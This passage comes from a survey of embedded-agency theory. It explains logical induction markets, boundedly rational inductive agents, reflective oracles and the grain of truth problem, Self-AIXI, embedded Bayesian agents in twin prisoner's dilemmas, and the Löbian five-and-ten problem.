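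Updating doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose the prior gave a positive probability to all the theorems being true together. As proofs came in, the prior probability that all the theorems proved so far were true would fall towards that number. After finitely many updates, the agent would therefore be at least 90% sure that all the remaining theorems were true. It would then give every provable sentence a probability of at least 90% and every refutable one at most 10%, so a program could tell which kind a sentence was by checking whether its probability was above 50%. Logicians have proved that no program can do this either. The prior must therefore give probability zero to all the theorems being true together.

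So realizability fails for mathematics too. A Bayesian's beliefs are sure to settle only if the prior didn't rule out the evidence, which it did here. For example, the agent's prior might wrongly treat whether even or odd digits are more common in pi as evidence about a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Its belief in that sentence can then swing back and forth forever as it computes the digits, like the beliefs of the agent with two false hypotheses about a fair coin.

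### A standard that is too strict

The usual defence of the laws of probability is a betting argument from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth \$1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and only people whose odds obey the laws of probability are immune to all Dutch books.

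No limited reasoner can meet that standard. A bookmaker who has computed that a far-off digit of pi is 3 can sell the sensible reasoner a ticket on 7 for 10 cents. The ticket was always certain to lose, so this is also a Dutch book. As the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990, the bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting test but limit the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can work out in a reasonable time. Their reasoner may lose some bets to people who know more, but it must not lose without limit to any of these strategies.

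### A market in sentences

They describe the reasoner as a market. Every sentence of arithmetic has a share that is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day $n$ is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile a slow theorem prover publishes results. On day $n$ it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

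A trader is a program that places orders each day. The number of steps it uses may grow only polynomially with $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Its orders can depend on past and present prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price makes only a tiny change in an order.

Some sentences will never be proved or refuted, so the theory needs a way to value shares that never pay out. It values a trader's holdings in every world, meaning every assignment of true and false to the sentences, that fits the theorems published so far. Let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day $i$, including the cash it pays, and let $W(\cdot)$ be their value in world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

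$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ fits the theorems published by day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper one. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has risked at most \$4.50 before then. From then on, its profit is 50 cents for every day it has traded, which grows without limit, so the market isn't a logical inductor.

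Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and their prices are 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost \$5 in total and are worth at least \$10 in every remaining world, even if neither sentence can ever be proved.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run such a market. Each day, their algorithm does the following:

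1. It takes the first $n$ traders from a fixed list that includes every efficient trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget in a world that is still possible.
3. It merges the copies into one large firm, in which the copy of trader $k$ with budget $b$ has weight $2^{-k-b}$.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's orders that day gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world.

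The firm can therefore never gain more than \$1 in total. If some trader could exploit the market, the firm would own a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings, and the other members could lose at most \$2 between them. The firm's gains would then be unlimited too, which contradicts the \$1 limit.

Step 4 looks circular, because the prices depend on the firm's orders and the orders depend on the prices. To show that suitable prices exist, take any set of prices $p$ and adjust each one by the number of shares the firm would buy:

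$$p'(\varphi) = \max\big(0,\ \min(1,\ p(\varphi) + T(p)[\varphi])\big)$$

Here $T(p)[\varphi]$ is the firm's order for sentence $\varphi$ at those prices, with sales counted as negative. The result changes continuously with $p$ and stays between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it at \$1 or sells it at \$0, and none of these can make money. For example, if the firm's order for a sentence is 0.6 minus the sentence's price in dollars, the firm buys at 20 cents, sells at 90 and does nothing at 60, so the market sets the price at 60 cents.

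The argument would fail if traders could change their orders abruptly. For example, suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would trade at every price. But if a trader's order changes continuously with the price, it can't go from buying to selling without ordering nothing at some price in between. In a logical inductor, the prices of such sentences approach 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on.

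### What a logical inductor learns

The first result is that every price converges. If a price instead kept dropping below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. Updating on proofs couldn't ensure convergence. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability exactly. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and in between for sentences that the axioms don't decide.

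A reasoner could achieve that much by waiting for proofs, so timely learning is the more useful property. Suppose the warehouse has a scheduling program that always picks aisle 1, 2 or 3 but takes longer to run on each new list of orders. Sentence $n$ says that the program will pick one of these aisles for the $n$th list. Proving the sentence by running the program may take ten days for the first list and a hundred for the second. The market's price for sentence $n$ on day $n$ still approaches \$1 as $n$ grows, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying the underpriced sentences and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

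When traders can find no pattern, market prices come to match the frequency. For ever more distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided no efficient trader can pick out digits that are more likely than the others to be 7s. If the price stayed at 15 cents, traders would make money by selling.

The market is also well calibrated. Of the sentences it prices near 80 cents, about 80% turn out to be true, as long as that frequency settles down. It may not settle if, for example, sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and all the sentences in a block are true or false together, depending on one unpredictable digit. Then 50 cents is the right price for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true ones, at least 90% of the sentences priced at 50 cents have turned out to be true.

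The last property is self-trust. If a logical inductor supposes that it will price a sentence above 95 cents on some later day, it values the sentence at about 95 cents or more now. Self-referential sentences need a more careful statement of this property. Self-trust lets an agent leave a hard question to its future self and expect a better answer. Results by Gödel and others rule out strong forms of this trust for a reasoner that relies only on formal proof.

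### The price of these guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal". It finds prices by brute force, and just a hundred sentences priced in whole cents give more than $10^{200}$ price lists to search. They present the algorithm as a theoretical account of good reasoning and suggest that methods that need less computation might imitate it in a limited field, using fast traders and approximate prices.

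The guarantees also hold only in the limit. A market that set arbitrary prices for its first billion days and then followed the algorithm would still be a logical inductor. No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to come within a given distance of \$1. If one could, we could use the market to determine whether any sentence was a theorem, which no program can do.

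Mercier and colleagues object to probabilities of this kind in general. They show that a distribution which respects every theorem can at best be "limit computable". A program can produce guesses that approach the right number, but it can't give a margin of error for any guess, or even tell whether the guess is too high or too low. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". The objection is strong for anyone who wants the probability of one particular sentence. Timely learning partly answers it for long series of similar sentences, because from some point in the series onward the market's estimate for each sentence is nearly right on schedule, though nobody knows where that point is.

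Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can have consistent beliefs in the limit and also become certain of every true generalisation after seeing enough examples of it. For example, a logical inductor comes to expect that any particular search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will fail, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. Mercier and colleagues are still looking for a computable probability function that learns logically. One of their suggestions is to spread probability over "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. The agent would then no longer have to know every theorem, but only to conclude B once it had learned both A and that A implies B.

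Logical induction's most serious gap for an agent is that it has no decision rule. It can't focus computation on the one sentence that matters for a choice, and it doesn't estimate the value of a computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need.

An agent that uses the market's prices to calculate expected utilities can be misled about actions it doesn't take. Suppose a robot's market wrongly implies that the short cut would earn nothing. The robot never takes the short cut, so bets on what would happen if it did are never tested, and no trader can profit by correcting the price. The robot could fix this by sometimes acting at random, but it would then have to choose actions it considers worse.

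### Testing promises instead of prices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar test directly to choices. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward (between 0 and 1) and then sees what it gets. A hypothesis is any efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

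- Its estimates are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good grounds for rejecting it. It must have followed the hypothesis's advice again and again, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round an agent can take a known payment or bet on a distant binary digit of pi, with the bet paying 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Bayesian theory's only guidance is to compute the digit. One hypothesis recommends taking the payment and promises exactly that amount. That promise always holds, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis, and the agent's estimate of its reward must end up at least as high as the payment. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable, the bet pays 0.5 on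 average, so this hypothesis also passes its tests, as do those that promise 0.499 and so on.

The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.5 or the payment, whichever is larger. Because it can't overestimate, it must also earn at least that much. It can do that only by betting when the payment is below 0.5 and taking the payment when it is above. If payments are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this earns an average of 0.625 a round, compared with 0.5 for always betting or always taking the payment.

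Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much goes broke. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but has no limit in total, so even a discredited one can eventually afford another test. With one allowance they suggest, all the hypotheses together receive about 24 points over a million rounds. Overestimates can't add up to more than the total allowance, so they average at most about 0.00002 points a round.

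This takes far less computation than logical induction. The agent's running time has to grow only slightly faster than the limit on its hypotheses' running time. But its guarantees, too, hold only in the long run, and it considers only the reward for the present decision. The repeated tests are also dangerous in a world with traps. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a high reward for driving off the loading dock, the agent has to try it, and a real robot may not survive. The theory also doesn't require the agent's estimates to be logically consistent with one another, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could.

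The theory of boundedly rational inductive agents does handle a decision that defeats a logically omniscient agent. The first option gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 1 if the agent's own program, facing this choice, would take the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew it would take the first option should switch to the second, and one that knew it would take the second should switch back, so no deterministic agent can both know what it will do and choose the best option. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the first option almost every time, because the hypothesis that recommends it always predicts the reward correctly, and the agent never has to work out what the second option would have given.

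## How can an agent predict itself and other agents of its own size?

When an agent meets others as capable as itself, its reward can depend on how well it predicts them and how well they predict it. In the game of matching pennies, for example, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Alice scores a point if the sides match, and Bob scores a point if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that can read each other's code, and each runs the other to predict what it will show. Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's again, and so on without end, so neither program ever shows a coin.

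More computing power doesn't help, because Alice and Bob can't both make definite forecasts that are correct. If Bob forecasts that Alice will show heads, he shows tails. If Alice correctly forecasts his tails, she shows tails too, which makes Bob's forecast wrong. Like the road builders who read the map, each player makes a forecast false by responding to it.

Game theorists usually answer with a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails by a fair coin toss. But as Demski and Garrabrant point out, this solution takes the agents' knowledge of their world as given. It doesn't explain how an agent that starts out ignorant of the other player could learn to play this way.

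### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who repeat the same game forever and see all of each other's moves. Each player starts with a prior over the others' policies and always plays the best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each prior gives positive probability to the others' actual policies, a condition called a "grain of truth".

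This condition is realizability for a world that contains other reasoners, and it is harder to meet than the ordinary kind. Suppose Alice has a list of policies that Bob might follow, and Bob has a list for Alice. If Alice's best response to her beliefs about Bob isn't on Bob's list, we can add it. But that changes Bob's beliefs, so his best response may be a policy that isn't on Alice's list. Adding it may change Alice's best response again. A solution therefore needs a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its policies the other agent follows. Finding a large list of this kind is the grain of truth problem.

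Small solutions are easy to find. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, recount an example from Kalai and Lehrer that uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With one common choice of rewards, a player earns the following in each round:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
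| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Each policy on the list cooperates until some chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One policy never defects first. If Alice is almost sure that Bob will start defecting in round 10, her best response is to start in round 9, and that policy is on the list too. But the list is very narrow. For example, it has no policy that forgives a defection. At the other extreme, a list of all possible policies contains every best response, but it is too large for any prior to give each policy a positive probability.

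John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that, for a broad range of repeated games, no list can meet four apparently reasonable conditions at once:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The list stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every policy on the list that randomises, the list has a deterministic policy that always picks an action to which the randomising policy gives more than some minimum probability.
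- Each player always has a nearly best response on the list.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. If Alice follows a deterministic policy, some policy for Bob beats her in every round. If her prior includes Bob's policy and she learns to predict it, she will foresee each loss and switch her coin. Her original policy was therefore not a good response to her beliefs.

### Reflective oracles

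In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever finishes. Oracles normally form a hierarchy, in which one oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, a stronger one answers questions about programs that consult the first, and so on. No oracle in the hierarchy can answer all such questions about programs that consult it. To predict each other, two players of equal power would each need an oracle one level above the other's, which is impossible.

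In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can consult that same oracle. It takes only questions of the form "Is the probability that program $T$, given input $x$, outputs heads greater than $p$?" The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

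This freedom to randomise avoids the paradox. Consider a contrary program that queries whether its own probability of outputting heads is greater than 1/2, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. A program can refer to itself by the same trick that lets it print its own code. Let $q$ be its probability of outputting heads.

1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes. The program would then always output tails, which would make $q$ zero.
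2. If $q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no. The program would then always output heads, which would make $q$ one.
3. So $q$ must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle may randomise.
4. The program outputs heads whenever the answer is no, so the oracle has to answer no exactly half the time.

If the program's query uses 0.7 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.7$, and the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time.

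An agent can use such questions to measure another program's probabilities without running that program. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions locate the probability to within a thousandth. The players can therefore predict each other without simulating each other endlessly. This also works for programs that may never finish, because the oracle fills in the missing probability. If a program outputs heads 30% of the time, outputs tails 20% of the time and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats its probability of heads as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.8.

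To choose an action, a player needs to know which one has the higher expected reward. It could estimate both rewards more and more closely, but if they were equal it would never find out. Wyeth and colleagues have the player build a small program that outputs "heads" with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\text{heads}) - V(\text{tails}) + 1\big]$$

where $V$ is the expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes.

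In a single round of matching pennies, Alice's expected reward for heads is the probability that Bob shows heads, so her small program outputs "heads" with that same probability. If Bob's probability were above 1/2, Alice would always show heads. Bob would see this and always show tails, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so Bob must show heads exactly half the time. By the same argument, so must Alice. Both players are only looking for the better action, but they end up randomising because no other pair of strategies is consistent.

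Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano showed that reflective oracles exist, but their proof gave no way to construct one. In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. This means a program can make guesses that approach the oracle's answers, but it can't determine how far off its current guess is.

### Learning to play against equals

With a reflective oracle, a large list of policies solves the grain of truth problem. The list consists of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. It includes all computable policies, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that it also includes a best response to any reasonable prior over the list. Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the list fails the theorem's condition on deterministic policies, since some of the randomising policies on the list have no deterministic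 counterpart there.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that if the players know the game, repeat it forever and see each other's moves, they eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount by changing policy. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response and so never needs to randomise.

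If the players don't know the game, Bayesian reasoning isn't enough. A player may believe that trying anything new is too dangerous, and so never find out that it is safe. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. They prove that in any computable game, the probability that each agent's policy is within a given small distance of the best response approaches one. The agents don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

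In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young published an argument that seems to rule out such results. Suppose someone adds a tiny random amount to each reward in matching pennies. Two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise, and players who don't randomise can't both predict each other and play to win. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it also shows how much the players' coordination depends on the oracle.

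All the players have to use the same reflective oracle, because different ones can give different answers. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents, although they suggest it might suit members of one culture or parts of one mind. Without it, they see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to play a Nash equilibrium. For example, someone who has noticed that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors usually picks rock will pick paper.

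### Agents that forecast their own actions

The shared oracle is easier to defend when an agent only has to predict itself. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. AIXI plans by searching through its possible future actions, whereas Self-AIXI compares only its possible next actions and predicts what it will do after that. People often plan this way. Someone deciding whether to buy a gym membership does well to forecast how often they will go, rather than design the best possible training schedule.

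An agent that looks only one step ahead can, in principle, come to plan fully. At first it improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. As it learns to predict those improvements, one further step of planning amounts to two, and so on. Catt and colleagues assumed that the agent's own policy was among those it considered possible, and Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a case where it is. The proof that Self-AIXI becomes as good as a full planner also requires the agent's forecasts to stay fairly sensible after actions it wouldn't normally take. Meulemans and colleagues show that this condition fails for a simplicity prior of the kind AIXI uses. They avoid the condition by using agents that look further ahead over time.

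Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI combines them. An adversary who chooses joint AIXI's actions can prevent it from learning even that each percept copies the previous action. They consider this worst case because joint AIXI's own actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so its beliefs don't guarantee anything about which actions it will take.

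The failure comes from programs that stop printing. Suppose the programs that fit the history so far give the correct next percept a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.01, and the remaining 0.39 belongs to programs that print nothing more. An adversary can keep that share from shrinking to zero, so the probability of the correct percept never settles near one. Normalising the distribution divides the probabilities of the two percepts by their total, 0.61, which raises the correct one to 0.98. This adjustment lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment on AIXI's list. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. A version of AIXI built on a reflective oracle avoids this problem with its own actions because its own policy is among its hypotheses.

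### Beliefs about universes

Meulemans and colleagues also give the agent a single set of beliefs about itself and its surroundings. Their embedded Bayesian agent considers a list of universes, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions too, so they can be evidence about the world, which matters most when the world contains agents like itself.

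In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and knows it. The twins will make the same choice, so they will each earn 2 points if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. An embedded agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that its twin will cooperate, so it cooperates.

The agent doesn't have to know from the start that it faces a copy. Suppose two identical agents play repeated rounds and care only about the present one. Each gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that somebody drew the other's policy independently from the same pool. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy from the pool would defect in each of the first $k$ rounds, if the other player did too. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

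$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

This rises with every round in which the players match, because two independent policies would have agreed so often only by coincidence. If the other player is a copy, cooperating earns 1 point more than defecting. If not, it earns 1 point less, whatever the other player does. The agent should therefore cooperate once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, and $m_k$ halves with each of the first few rounds:

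| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | Defect |
| 1 | 18% | Defect |
| 2 | 31% | Defect |
| 3 | 47% | Defect |
| 4 | 64% | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fifth round and cooperate from then on. But this outcome depends on the prior. If a fifth of the pool always defects, matching defections are weaker evidence that the other agent is a copy. The probability of a copy then never rises above 36%, and the two identical agents defect forever.

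Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity favours a high $\alpha$. A universe with two copies of one agent takes roughly half as many bits to describe as a universe with two different agents of the same complexity. They also prove that a simplicity prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. Many AI agents run on the same model, so an agent may often have good reason to think others resemble it.

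### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, a player considering a new policy assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues drop this assumption. In their subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are linked to those of others. These beliefs must also match what happens when all the agents follow their policies. In a repeated game, embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth end up close to such an equilibrium.

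If the twins always cooperate, they never observe what would follow a defection. Their beliefs about it still matter, because those beliefs keep them cooperating. An embedded equilibrium determines such beliefs by a rule that all the agents share. Suppose the twins both defect with some tiny probability and otherwise both cooperate, and that this probability shrinks towards zero. However small it gets, if one twin defects, so does the other. Defecting is then worth 1 point and cooperating 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Suppose instead that each twin defects independently with that tiny probability. Defecting is then worth almost 3 points, so mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The actual behaviour is the same in both cases, so the agents could never learn from observation which rule is right.

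Outside repeated games with known rewards, the subjective version allows almost any behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. For example, an agent may be convinced that any departure from its habits would be a disaster, and since it never departs from them, it never learns otherwise. Ordinary Bayesian agents can get stuck this way too, but embedded agents can also get stuck by taking their own unusual action as evidence that they live in a bad universe.

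Meulemans and colleagues supply the grain of truth by adapting reflective oracles to universes. They also construct an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a prediction rule that covers programs using that same rule. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't have to assign outputs to programs that never finish, but it requires all the agents to share one prior and limits how many steps ahead they can plan.

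### The causal objection

Many philosophers and most game theorists think that Alice should defect. Under causal decision theory, an agent should judge an action only by its effects, and Alice's choice has no effect on her twin's. If the twin cooperates, Alice earns 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the twin defects, she earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting therefore earns her one more point in either case. On this view, cooperating may give Alice evidence that her twin is cooperating too, but she shouldn't give up a point for that evidence.

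Embedded agents instead follow evidential decision theory, in which the best action is the one the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. Its defenders can point out that evidential twins earn 2 points each and causal twins only 1. Causal decision theorists usually reply that an evidential twin would have earned 3 by defecting. Defenders of the evidential theory answer that this could never have happened, because exact copies make the same choice.

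Evidential and causal decision theorists agree that the twins will do the same thing, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when Alice asks what would happen if she chose differently. The theorems about embedded agents can't settle this disagreement because they assume the evidential answer. Meulemans and colleagues say they chose that answer because it gives agents new ways to cooperate and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. These are good reasons to study such agents, but a causal theorist can accept both and still defect.

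Imperfect copies are even harder to reason about. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies of itself, and that this control drops sharply as the copies become less exact. They don't know how to make the idea precise.

Being predictable also matters when the other player is nothing like a copy of the agent. In one of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If the card is low, she would lose nothing by showing it. But Bob understands how she thinks, so if she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. She loses 50 cents on average with that policy, but only 25 if she always hides the card. She would therefore like to commit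 in advance to hiding the card, even when it is low.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, generalises this to the rule that an agent should do whatever it would have committed to before it learned anything. The rule gives good results in the card game and in many problems with copies and predictors, but it requires the earlier self to foresee every situation that could arise, which an agent much smaller than its world can't do.

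### Five dollars or ten

An agent that knows itself well can fail to compare its options, even when no other agents are involved. Suppose it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five. Its expected payoff if it takes the five is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it can't compare the two options.

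Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that relies on proofs can take a five-dollar bill instead of a ten. Their agent knows its own code and the code of its universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs about how much it would get from each bill. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five would leave it better off, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let $P$ be the statement "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5 dollars, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing."

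1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The first half of $P$ is then true, because the agent gets 5 dollars.
3. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this much by studying its own code.
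5. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, whenever we can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, we can prove $P$ itself.
6. So $P$ does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

The agent makes no logical error. It takes the five because it has proved that the ten is worthless, and the proof works only because it takes the five. A different agent might search for proofs of what each bill leads to, starting with the shortest, and then take the better bill. In this simple universe it would find the obvious proofs and take the ten. But misleading proofs can be short too, so in a universe that is harder to reason about, it may find a misleading one first.

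If the agent is somewhat uncertain about its own behaviour, it can avoid dividing by zero, but its beliefs about the action it doesn't expect to take could still be absurd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path, and would take the right-hand one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects the right-hand path to go badly, because its circuits would be damaged if it went that way. If that is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the paths. Embedded Bayesian agents have a similar weakness. Meulemans and colleagues require them to give every action some probability so that the calculation is possible, but the answer may still not be sensible.

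A more practical remedy is for the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. This gives it real experience of the alternatives, but what it learns from taking an action unexpectedly may not apply when it takes that action habitually. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, which could then be profitable, but would never hire someone who planned to steal.

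The players with a reflective oracle don't face the five-and-ten problem, because the theory describes each player's environment as a function that gives a result for every action, including those the player never takes. Alexei has the same advantage with his video game. The players can reason about other minds as ordinary parts of the world, but each player still chooses from outside its environment.

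### Equal players with unlimited power

Reflective oracles remove one of the limits on an embedded agent. With a reflective oracle, an agent can hold consistent beliefs about a world full of equally powerful agents, all of them forming beliefs about it, and can learn the truth about those agents. The paradoxes of self-reference don't prevent this, as long as the agent accepts probabilities where a definite forecast would make itself false.

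These models put no limits on memory or computation. Demski and Garrabrant note that agents with a reflective oracle need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Alice and Bob are the same size only because both are unlimited. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of the oracle-based version of AIXI, and the main one, and say that it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. An agent that already computes everything has no reason to want a faster processor. The world also can't damage or rewrite these agents, whereas it can in Orseau and Ring's theory, where the agent is a pattern inside the world.

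Limit computability narrows the gap a little, because a real computer can run a program whose guesses approach the oracle's answers. No one has proved as good a result for AIXI itself. But the players would have to act before they knew whether the guesses had settled, and if they stopped the program at different times, they might in effect be consulting different oracles.

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another is a practical counterpart to the oracle. It forecasts without simulating anyone, so it can't fall into an endless loop. When its forecasts are poor, it can reason explicitly for a few rounds about what each player expects of the other. This adds computation but no information, and in some games the result depends on when the reasoning stops. In matching pennies, Alice wins if the two coins match and Bob wins if they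 differ. If Alice guesses that Bob will show heads, she should show heads. If Bob foresees that, he should show tails. If Alice foresees that in turn, she should show tails, so Bob should show heads, which was Alice's first guess. No finite number of rounds leads to tossing a fair coin, the answer that the oracle gives immediately.
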